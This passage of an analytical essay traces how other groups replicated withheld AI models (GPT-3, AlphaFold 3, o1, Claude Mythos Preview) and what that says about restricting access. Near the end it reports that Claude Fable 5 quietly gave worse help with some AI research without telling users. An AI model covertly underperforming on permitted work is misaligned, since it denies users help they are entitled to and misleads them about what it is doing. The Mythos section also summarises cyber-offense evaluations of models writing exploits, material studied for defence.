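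But other developers had built such models much sooner. DeepMind had a better one, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, but didn't announce it for another year. Cottier identified nine models comparable to GPT-3 that other developers built before OPT, and none of those developers made the weights widely accessible. AI21 in Israel and Inspur in China instead offered interfaces like OpenAI's. Most developers who could match GPT-3 therefore followed OpenAI's example in restricting access. This is easy to miss because the closed models got less attention than the open ones as responses to OpenAI.

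Cottier concludes that the cost of computing slowed the spread of these models most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train them. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped it up most, ahead of sponsored computing and free software tools. The excitement really began some time after the paper came out, when early users posted on Twitter what they had made with the interface. Offering access may therefore have met some people's need for the model while also publicizing it to others.

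Cottier estimates from trends in training computation and one researcher's recollection that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (range 5 to 17). His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months (range 1 to 18). The evidence for this speedup is fairly thin. A DeepMind researcher told him that the Gopher team had already started on larger models and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". If the estimate is right, OpenAI sped up its rivals' work by showing that GPT-3 was possible rather than by withholding the weights.

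Cottier also estimated how much OpenAI affected each replication by publishing some ingredients and keeping others.

| Ingredient | Project | Cottier's best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, which OpenAI kept | GPT-NeoX-20B | Delayed it by two months | One to six months |
| Training code, which OpenAI kept | OPT-175B | Delayed it by two weeks | One to six weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, which were not public | GPT-NeoX-20B | Delayed it by four weeks | One to ten weeks |
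| Training settings, which OpenAI published | GPT-NeoX-20B | Saved two weeks | Zero to six weeks |
| Training settings, which OpenAI published | Any copy of GPT-3 | Saved 8% of the computing cost | 1% to 20% |

These are rough judgements. Cottier estimated two months mainly because EleutherAI's volunteers, most of them very part-time, worked on their code for over a year. Still, the missing code and data together account for only about three of the 19 months that EleutherAI needed, and for much less of the time that Meta needed. The cost of the training run protected OpenAI far more, but it fell anyway. By 2022 newer chips and better software had reduced it to about $1.7 million for OPT.

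The published GPT-3 settings saved money because a team normally has to run trials to find good ones. EleutherAI could not afford many trials at full size, so it chose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, between those of two GPT-3 models. Code released by other developers also helped. GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and BLOOM all used NVIDIA's Megatron code.

### Image generators and a leaked model

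Image generators spread much faster. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. That August, Stability AI officially released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could do much the same. Stable Diffusion took about a sixth as much computation to train as GPT-3. Cottier roughly estimated that it was 36 times cheaper to train once better chips were also taken into account.

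The cost explains how others could catch up in four months, but not why they wanted to. The method behind Stable Diffusion dates from a paper of December 2021, before the public knew about DALL-E 2, and hobbyists had started even earlier. In July 2021 OpenAI released some image models that it thought were safe because they could draw only a fixed set of subjects. According to EleutherAI, one of its members had combined them within six days with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches captions to images, so that they would draw whatever a user described. Stability AI later hired most of the EleutherAI members who worked on images. DALL-E 2 may have given these people something to match, but they were already working on free alternatives.

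Meta's LLaMA is often included in the same story, although it spread through a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, as it had with OPT. About a week later somebody put them on a public file-sharing network, so people could get the model without replicating it. Meta's licence still prohibited commercial use, and in April a group led by the company Together began RedPajama, a project to replicate LLaMA's training data and build models that businesses could use. In July Meta released Llama 2 on terms that allowed most companies to use it.

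### Who keeps the movement going?

AI researchers believed in openness long before GPT-3. Phang and colleagues trace their own commitment to 2001, when forty researchers resigned from the board of a subscription journal in support of a free one. That belief explains why people were receptive to EleutherAI's project, but CoreWeave, Meta and the French state paid for the models, and each had other uses for a large model. *BLOOM (2022)* presents its collaboration as a way to achieve what no single research group could, but the collaboration still depended on a government-funded computer.

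EleutherAI is the organisation most likely to have been created by OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3, and it stopped competing on size once others had released larger public models. By the end of 2022 the largest of these matched GPT-3's size, and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth place. EleutherAI writes that researchers no longer depended on it for access, so it was free to study how models work, as it had always intended. This fits a group that mainly needed a model, since one that mainly resented OpenAI might have been expected to go on and copy its next model.

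In 2022 Cottier predicted that reactive openness would last for at least another five years. He was 70% confident that at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to spread their capabilities, and 80% confident that less wealthy groups would remain frustrated enough to create demand for such sharing. With a year left, the prediction of continued openness has held up well, since by Mozilla's figure open-weight models are only about four months behind the best models. He also expected the leading developers to publish less, and OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4.

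More recent open releases are less clearly a reaction to closed models. Meta, which Cottier had named as a possible source of open models, became more hesitant about releasing them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Chinese companies took over much of the role. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that closed models give only temporary protection and that publishing earns a company respect and helps it attract talent. DeepSeek published more of its internal code in February 2025, shortly after releasing R1, its answer to OpenAI's o1, and said that sharing code would speed up progress for everyone.

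An engineer at Moonshot, another Chinese developer, gave similar reasons after the company released Kimi K2 in July 2025. He thought a closed model would have attracted far less attention, and he valued the tools that outsiders built for the open one within a day. He also thought openness kept the company honest, because outsiders could run the same weights and check its results. The French company Mistral described its open releases of December 2025 as a way to put AI in people's hands, though it had withheld the weights of Mistral Medium 3 that May. A company that opens some models and sells access to others is probably choosing whatever suits its business at the time. These developers compare themselves with closed rivals, but they mostly talk about reputation, recruitment and outside help, which they would want even if nobody had ever withheld a model.

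Governments have interests of their own. France wanted a use for its supercomputer, and Cottier notes that state-backed Chinese laboratories were already supplying money and computing power for large models in 2022. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards and the government wanted those standards to be American.

Open models have also put pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, though he added that not everyone at the company shared his view. That August, OpenAI published the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Competition seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the complaints about GPT-3 did.

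## What happened when AlphaFold 3 and OpenAI's o1 appeared without the means to rebuild them?

OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because of the danger of misuse. Two launches in 2024 give some idea of how much the stated reason matters, because commercial motives outweighed concerns about danger in both. In May, Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, without releasing its code or weights. In September, OpenAI launched o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid both the reasoning and the training method.

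### The protest over AlphaFold 3

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body. Determining a shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, announced in 2020, predicted many shapes accurately enough to earn its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. Anyone could download the weights, and biologists had grown used to studying and adapting the model.

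AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described the model in *Nature* on 8 May and included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a programmer still has to turn into working software. Other scientists could run the model only through a website, which allowed ten predictions a day, barred commercial use and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules. They therefore couldn't try it on a new drug, although one of the paper's central claims was that it could make such predictions.

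Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, had a commercial reason for these limits. Its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, helped develop AlphaFold 3 and kept the right to use it commercially. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, DeepMind's head of AI science told *Nature* that the lab had to balance scientists' access against Alphabet's wish to "pursue commercial drug discovery".

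Stephanie Wankowicz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalled "emails flying" within an hour, asking how anyone could test the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. She and nine colleagues wrote an open letter to *Nature*'s editors, which over 1,050 scientists had endorsed by the end of May. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, complain that the website was too limited for checking the results or using the model on a large scale, and that turning the pseudocode into software would waste months. They wanted journals to enforce their own rules on sharing code, whoever the authors were. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought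 a paper disclosing so little belonged on a company website.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, after considering matters such as biosecurity, and that the pseudocode would help others reproduce the work. But DeepMind's John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. A writer for Undark found no explicit statement from DeepMind that biosecurity was a reason for limiting access.

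A week after receiving the letter, *Nature* gave a different defence in an unsigned editorial, arguing that journals should work with private companies so that more corporate research is peer reviewed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, objected that the journal expected academics but not companies to provide their code, which could lower standards across the field.

After the protest letter collected more than 500 signatures, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. DeepMind also doubled the website's daily limit. The companies may have intended to release the model eventually, but the letter very probably led them to set a deadline. Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) dates the release to 11 November, six months and three days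 after the paper.

The terms were much stricter than AlphaFold 2's. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), only non-commercial organisations, such as universities and government bodies, may use the weights, and only for non-commercial work. DeepMind decides who gets them, and users may not retrain the model or distil it into another. The code has a Creative Commons licence that also rules out commercial use. In an *Addendum* to their *Nature* paper, the developers describe it as inference code, which runs a finished model, so the release did not help anyone who wanted to train a new one. DeepMind was still the only source of the weights in November 2026, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026).

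### Five copies, and who wanted them

By the time DeepMind released the weights, other groups had already published copies.

| Model | Maker | Release | Licence | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | The Chinese technology company Baidu | August 2024 | Academic research only | Comparable on common types of molecule |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | 9 September 2024 | Weights at first for non-commercial use, now Apache 2.0 | 77% against 76% on a test of placing small molecules |
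| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 20 November 2024 | MIT licence | About equal, slightly behind overall |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok | By January 2025; version 1 in February 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Version 1 is ahead on a range of tests |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold, a consortium of academics and companies | Preview in October 2025; training data in March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Competitive on most tasks |

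The Apache and MIT licences both allow commercial use, which DeepMind still forbids.

The teams that built models like AlphaFold 3 gave mostly practical reasons for doing so. *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2024) comes closest to complaining. It says that AlphaFold 3 was available only through a limited server and that this restricted further development. Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) describes "a few months of intense work" and says that everyone benefits when the company builds in partnership with researchers and industry. ByteDance's team wrote in *Protenix* that it wanted to make such models more accessible and their results easier to reproduce.

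Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, report that they first reproduced AlphaFold 3 from the description in its supplementary material, then changed the parts they thought they could improve. Training took about a quarter of the computing time that AlphaFold 3 had needed. They used about 270,000 predicted structures from a dataset that OpenFold had published. Structures from a later version, Boltz-1x, passed a set of physical checks, such as whether atoms overlap, 97% of the time, compared with about 58% for AlphaFold 3.

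Of the five, Boltz-1 is probably the best candidate for a counter-reaction. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) states that the dispute spurred its development. Boltz-1 appeared nine days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's weights, so the MIT team must have started when the website was still the only way to use the model. But Wohlwend and colleagues express no grievance. Gabriele Corso had also previously led work on DiffDock, a program that predicts how drugs attach to proteins, so his group would presumably have kept building such tools whatever DeepMind did.

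If DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's weights under a permissive licence, though, the group might have adapted the original instead of training its own model. Understanding AI reports that many groups adapted AlphaFold 2 because preparing the data to retrain it was so expensive. Withholding AlphaFold 3 removed that option. This seems better evidence that DeepMind caused extra copies than the number of angry signatories, since most signatories never built anything.

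Other groups might well have rebuilt AlphaFold 3 anyway. Baidu had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2, even though its weights were public. AlQuraishi and two colleagues founded OpenFold in 2021 to do the same, because DeepMind had withheld the training code and some of the processed data. By June 2024 his group had begun rebuilding AlphaFold 3. He told GEN he wanted a version others could retrain, possibly on private data. DeepMind's November release did not allow this, so he would have needed his own version even if DeepMind had offered the same terms in May.

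OpenFold's copy took the longest, partly because the group also set out to recreate the training data. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's best predictions, and OpenFold had to generate its own. The project used roughly $17 million of donated computing, and AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset alone cost about $15 million.

Drug companies paid for much of OpenFold's work because they did not want to depend on Google. Split 37 ways, $17 million comes to less than $500,000 each, which Understanding AI reckons is cheaper than licensing a model from a supplier like Isomorphic. The companies also get early access and a vote on research priorities. They would probably have preferred to keep the model to themselves, but the academics building it insisted on publishing. These companies were customers whom the original developer had shut out, unlike Google when it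 sponsored copies of GPT-2.

By 2026 the copies had roughly caught up with AlphaFold 3, though not at everything. Protenix's first full version outperforms AlphaFold 3 with the same model size, training-data cut-off date and computing budget per prediction. *Benchmarking open-source tools* and *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* both report that the Boltz models remain slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3. But Boltz-2, released in June 2025, can also estimate how strongly a drug binds to its target. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) report in *Boltz-2* that the model approaches the accuracy of a standard physics simulation while running at least 1,000 times faster.

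Copies of AlphaFold 3 have more trouble with antibodies. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a benchmark in which AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target 47.9% of the time, well ahead of the other models tested. The OpenFold Consortium acknowledged in March 2026 that OpenFold3 still needed to improve on this task and made it a priority for the year.

### Guessing how o1 worked

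OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Before answering, the model writes a long "chain of thought" that breaks the problem into steps. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results and so makes whatever led to them more likely. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), OpenAI published a general account of this but not the details. Users received the final answer and a count of the tokens, or pieces of text, in the chain of thought, but they could not read the chain itself.

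In its announcement, OpenAI named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's chains of thought, along with user experience and the chance to monitor the model's unedited reasoning. Ordinary writing seldom records every step of an author's thinking, so anyone training a reasoning model has to find or create text that does. If o1's chains of thought had been visible, a rival could have trained its own model on them, a method called distillation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists protection against direct imitation among the effects of hiding them.

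People could use o1, so the restriction was milder than withholding GPT-2, but researchers still resented it. In *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a university team in China complained that the lack of transparency was slowing technical progress. The team began publishing its attempts to work out o1's method as it went along. It said it was not trying to match o1's performance, which would be extremely hard with so little information and so few resources. It proposed "journey learning", in which a model trains on whole attempts at a problem, including the mistakes and corrections, instead of only on clean solutions.

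By December, *o1-Coder* (2024) could list fifteen projects that analysed or imitated o1. Six were what it calls industrial releases, all from Chinese developers, including QwQ from Alibaba's Qwen team and an early version of DeepSeek's R1. So the more serious competitors were well advanced within three months, while OpenAI was still keeping its method secret.

### DeepSeek publishes a recipe

DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, with downloadable weights, a licence allowing commercial use and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. It first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its existing language model. The model generated several answers to each maths or programming problem, a program checked them, and training made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average for that problem. R1-Zero's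 score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. It also scored slightly higher than o1 on a broader set of maths problems (97.3% to 96.4%), but lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%).

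DeepSeek's own papers make it hard to describe R1 as a reaction to OpenAI's secrecy. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeekMath introduced the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1. The company was then trying to improve its models at mathematics, and the method used less memory than the usual one. The R1 paper, which does not present the work as a protest, credits OpenAI with being first to improve results by lengthening a model's chain of thought. It says that researchers still did not know how to do this well, and that DeepSeek wanted to see how far reinforcement learning could go without worked examples.

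OpenAI's announcement probably still helped DeepSeek, by showing that long chains of thought were worth investing in seriously and by giving it scores to aim for. But publishing the method would have helped more, so hiding it more likely delayed R1 than hastened it.

Others began copying R1 almost immediately, although anyone could download it. DeepSeek hadn't released its training data and code, and about a week after the release Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a project to recreate them. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced a simple form of R1-Zero's training for under $30, using a small model and a game about combining numbers. These groups evidently wanted to understand the method or use it on their own models, and weren't reacting to a lack of access.

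DeepSeek's published recipe was also incomplete. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that their first attempt to apply it to a mid-sized model scored 30% on the AIME problems, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same model. They reached 50% after several changes, and published their code and data. In their paper, DAPO, they complain that both OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key details. A developer that releases its weights and a long paper may therefore still leave others with a reason to rebuild its work.

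### Protest and rivalry

Chai-1 matched AlphaFold 3 on an important test after four months, and R1 matched o1 after slightly more than four. The similar timing is surprising because the AlphaFold 3 paper described most of the design, while OpenAI disclosed little more than the general idea of o1. DeepSeek didn't need a paper because it already had a strong language model, thousands of chips and a suitable training method. The Chinese university team had none of these advantages and didn't expect to match o1. By contrast, the pseudocode for AlphaFold 3 was enough for a group at MIT to compete with companies. A detailed paper seems to matter most to the groups least able to work out the method themselves.

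Protest did more than rivalry to help academics get AlphaFold 3 itself, since DeepMind set its deadline for the academic release in May, before any of the copies existed. That release did not help drug companies, so they depended on the copies. Researchers' complaints about o1 had no visible effect for months. Then R1 appeared and showed users its full reasoning, and in February 2025 OpenAI began to show a more detailed version of the reasoning in o3-mini, a successor to o1. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to a competitor, though it still did not publish its training method.

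The stated reason for withholding a model may matter more to people deciding whether to publish a copy than to people deciding whether to build one. Some groups kept copies of GPT-2 private out of respect for OpenAI's caution, but nobody is known to have held back a copy of AlphaFold 3 or o1 for a similar reason. The restrictions on HelixFold3 and the first version of Chai-1 concerned commercial use. Competitors have little reason to respect another company's wish to make money. But researchers were also more used to powerful open models by 2024, so the difference in stated reasons can't explain the whole contrast.

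Isomorphic has since become more secretive. In February 2026 it announced a successor to AlphaFold 3, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, in a post on its website and a 27-page technical report. It kept the model fully private, and Scientific American reported that developers of open-source tools were left guessing how to achieve similar results. Wankowicz and her colleagues had written in 2024 that an announcement with so little detail belonged on a company website. Isomorphic may have had more to protect by then, but a company that avoids journals also avoids their rules on sharing code and gives its rivals no pseudocode to start from.

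## What followed when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model is a general-purpose language model, but it proved exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to attack a system. These skills can help maintainers repair software, but they can also help criminals break into it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives these skills as the main reason for withholding it from general release.

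*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's security researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, the researchers gave it flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed, and it wrote 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had written two in several hundred attempts. The researchers had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so a rival could expect to reach it by making its own models better at programming, without learning how Anthropic built this one.

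The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

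### Who could use it

Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers who would be less careful with them. So Anthropic, like OpenAI with GPT-2, was only trying to gain time. Extra time is more useful against software flaws, which programmers can repair, than it was against fake text.

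The refusal also deprived people of something different. Claude models are closed-weight, so an ordinary release would have let customers use Mythos Preview but not download it. Such a release would also have let rivals distil the model, which the restriction made much harder. Compared with an ordinary release, withholding Mythos Preview probably slowed down copying, unless it annoyed or inspired someone enough to outweigh this.

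Some people doubted the stated reason. A footnote in the system card says that the restriction was not required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. Both reasons could be true, and a company short of computing power would find it easier to be cautious. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the restriction was the kind of responsible disclosure security researchers had long wanted. But he complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel" and could not judge the decision. For example, Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms.

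### Finding the same flaws with older models

Two security companies responded most quickly, by testing existing models on the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. They wanted to find out whether Mythos Preview could do anything that other models couldn't, and neither company built a similar model.

AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, and it published its test within two days of the announcement. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the faulty code from the surrounding software, gave it to small, cheap models with some background on what it did, and asked them to look for security problems (*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). Most of the models were open-weight. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. One open-weight model, OpenAI's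 GPT-OSS-120b, worked it out completely and another worked out most of it, but a third labeled the code secure.

Fort concluded that no single model is best at security, and that the surrounding system, which chooses where to look and checks the answers, matters more than the model. AISLE provides such a system, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion. But it published the models' full answers, and Fort said the test did not show that open models could find and exploit such flaws on their own.

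The main objection is that Fort had done the hardest part for the models. Recognising a flaw in a short excerpt is far easier than finding that excerpt among an operating system's millions of lines of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a writer with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems to check their security), objects that AISLE had shown the models where to look and given them hints. A reader soon strengthened the objection by giving one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, in which it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* saw this as a sign of terrible specificity,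 meaning that the models could not tell safe code from unsafe. Someone who used them to search a whole operating system might have to check thousands of false alarms.

Vidoc Security, which sells tools for finding flaws, set a somewhat harder test. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how the company used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use, with a free program that lets a model explore code. The tester chose the file, but the model divided it into sections, examined each one, and could look at other files. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

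| Software | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in all three runs | Found in all three runs |
| Botan (encryption) | Found in all three runs | Found in all three runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in all three runs | Not found |
| FFmpeg (video) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption) | Partial | Partial |

Scanning a file cost less than $30. In a later post, *Why Mythos doesn't change much*, Vidoc Security clarified that it had reproduced the findings but not the full FreeBSD exploit that Mythos Preview had written. Its models also had an advantage over Mythos Preview because Vidoc already knew which files contained a serious flaw.

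AISLE later answered part of the objection. Its *System Over Model* describes a tool that searches an entire codebase without anyone picking out excerpts. The tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a very small model, and found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE published it for anyone to use. The tool is probably the clearest counter-reaction to the announcement, since AISLE built it to follow up its test of Anthropic's examples. But a search tool for existing models is far cheaper to make than a new model.

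The findings in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) fit both sets of results. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It found less evidence of a leap in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. AISLE and Vidoc therefore showed that the less dangerous part of what Anthropic had restricted was already widely available.

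### GPT-5.5 arrives the same month

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April too, and anyone could pay to use it. It did about as well as Mythos Preview on several security tests. Sceptics saw this as the strongest evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, especially since no wave of cyberattacks followed.

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement of Mythos Preview, because training a leading model takes too long. At most, the announcement could have influenced when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and on what terms. GPT-5.5 is a good example of a near-equivalent model that arrives soon after another is withheld but wasn't built in response. If a volunteer group had published the same model that month, many people would probably have called it a reaction.

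The two models were also less alike than they first seemed. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners. Some of the tests were also too easy to show differences between the best models. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead of the trend. So within weeks customers could buy a model that was close to Mythos Preview at finding flaws but clearly weaker at exploiting them.

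### How far behind were the open models?

GPT-5.5 was closed too, so OpenAI could still monitor its users and cut them off. In July 2026, AISI published its first measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in security, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the closed model that had done about as well as each.

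AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short exercises, which ranged from tasks for a beginner with some technical background to tasks for an expert with over ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated network attacks, including The Last Ones, which each model tried ten times.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short exercises | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
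| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short exercises | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None: did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. This range is for the better of the two models, since DeepSeek's did worse on the long attack. AISI trusts the simulated attacks less, because it has fewer of them and can't always tell whether a model failed because it lacked security skill or because it lost track of a long task. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with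 Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

None of the closed models in this comparison was as strong as Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed models, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But if they stay four to seven months behind the earlier trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, they would take 11 to 14 months to catch up, until between March and June 2027. Both calculations are crude, and the second assumes that open models are not speeding up, although AISI's figures suggest that they have been.

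The next strong candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had earlier judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for security at its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in AISI's first test, though AISI seems to have tested the weaker version. K3 was closer to Opus 4.6, which was about five months old. Moonshot has since published K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

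Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found progress that fell short of Mythos Preview. Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, thought K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long tasks. K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of what it had learned. But when it looked for new flaws, it did not prove that any could do damage. So as of July, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview in these tests, which can't show whether a successor to K3 has done so since.

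Moonshot had been releasing models steadily, with Kimi K2.5 in January and a version of K2.7 in June, so K3 looks like the next in a series rather than a response to Anthropic. Distillation may have helped Moonshot build it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and suggests that K3's weakness in security fits the accusation. This is plausible because Anthropic had blocked most of its customers from getting answers about security. If the accusation is right, restricting those abilities delayed their spread, while wider access to the rest of the model helped a competitor. But an accusation from a government that regards China as a rival is weak evidence by itself.

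### Fable 5 and the export order

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which was slightly better at security than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. According to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), anyone could buy access to Fable 5, at twice the price of Opus 4.8. Smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests about hacking.

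Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the statement of 2 June is hard to understand. Perhaps the final tests went better than expected. The public waited only nine weeks for a model of this class, and after that the restriction applied mainly to its security skills.

The release of Fable 5 caused its own dispute because the model gave worse help with some AI research without notifying the user. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile", and a technology blogger who had never seen the AI community so angry about a major release. Anthropic quickly changed the rule so that users would at least know when it applied. The anger was about a hidden limit on a model researchers could use, so a company that quietly restricts a model to avoid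 protest risks provoking it if people find out.

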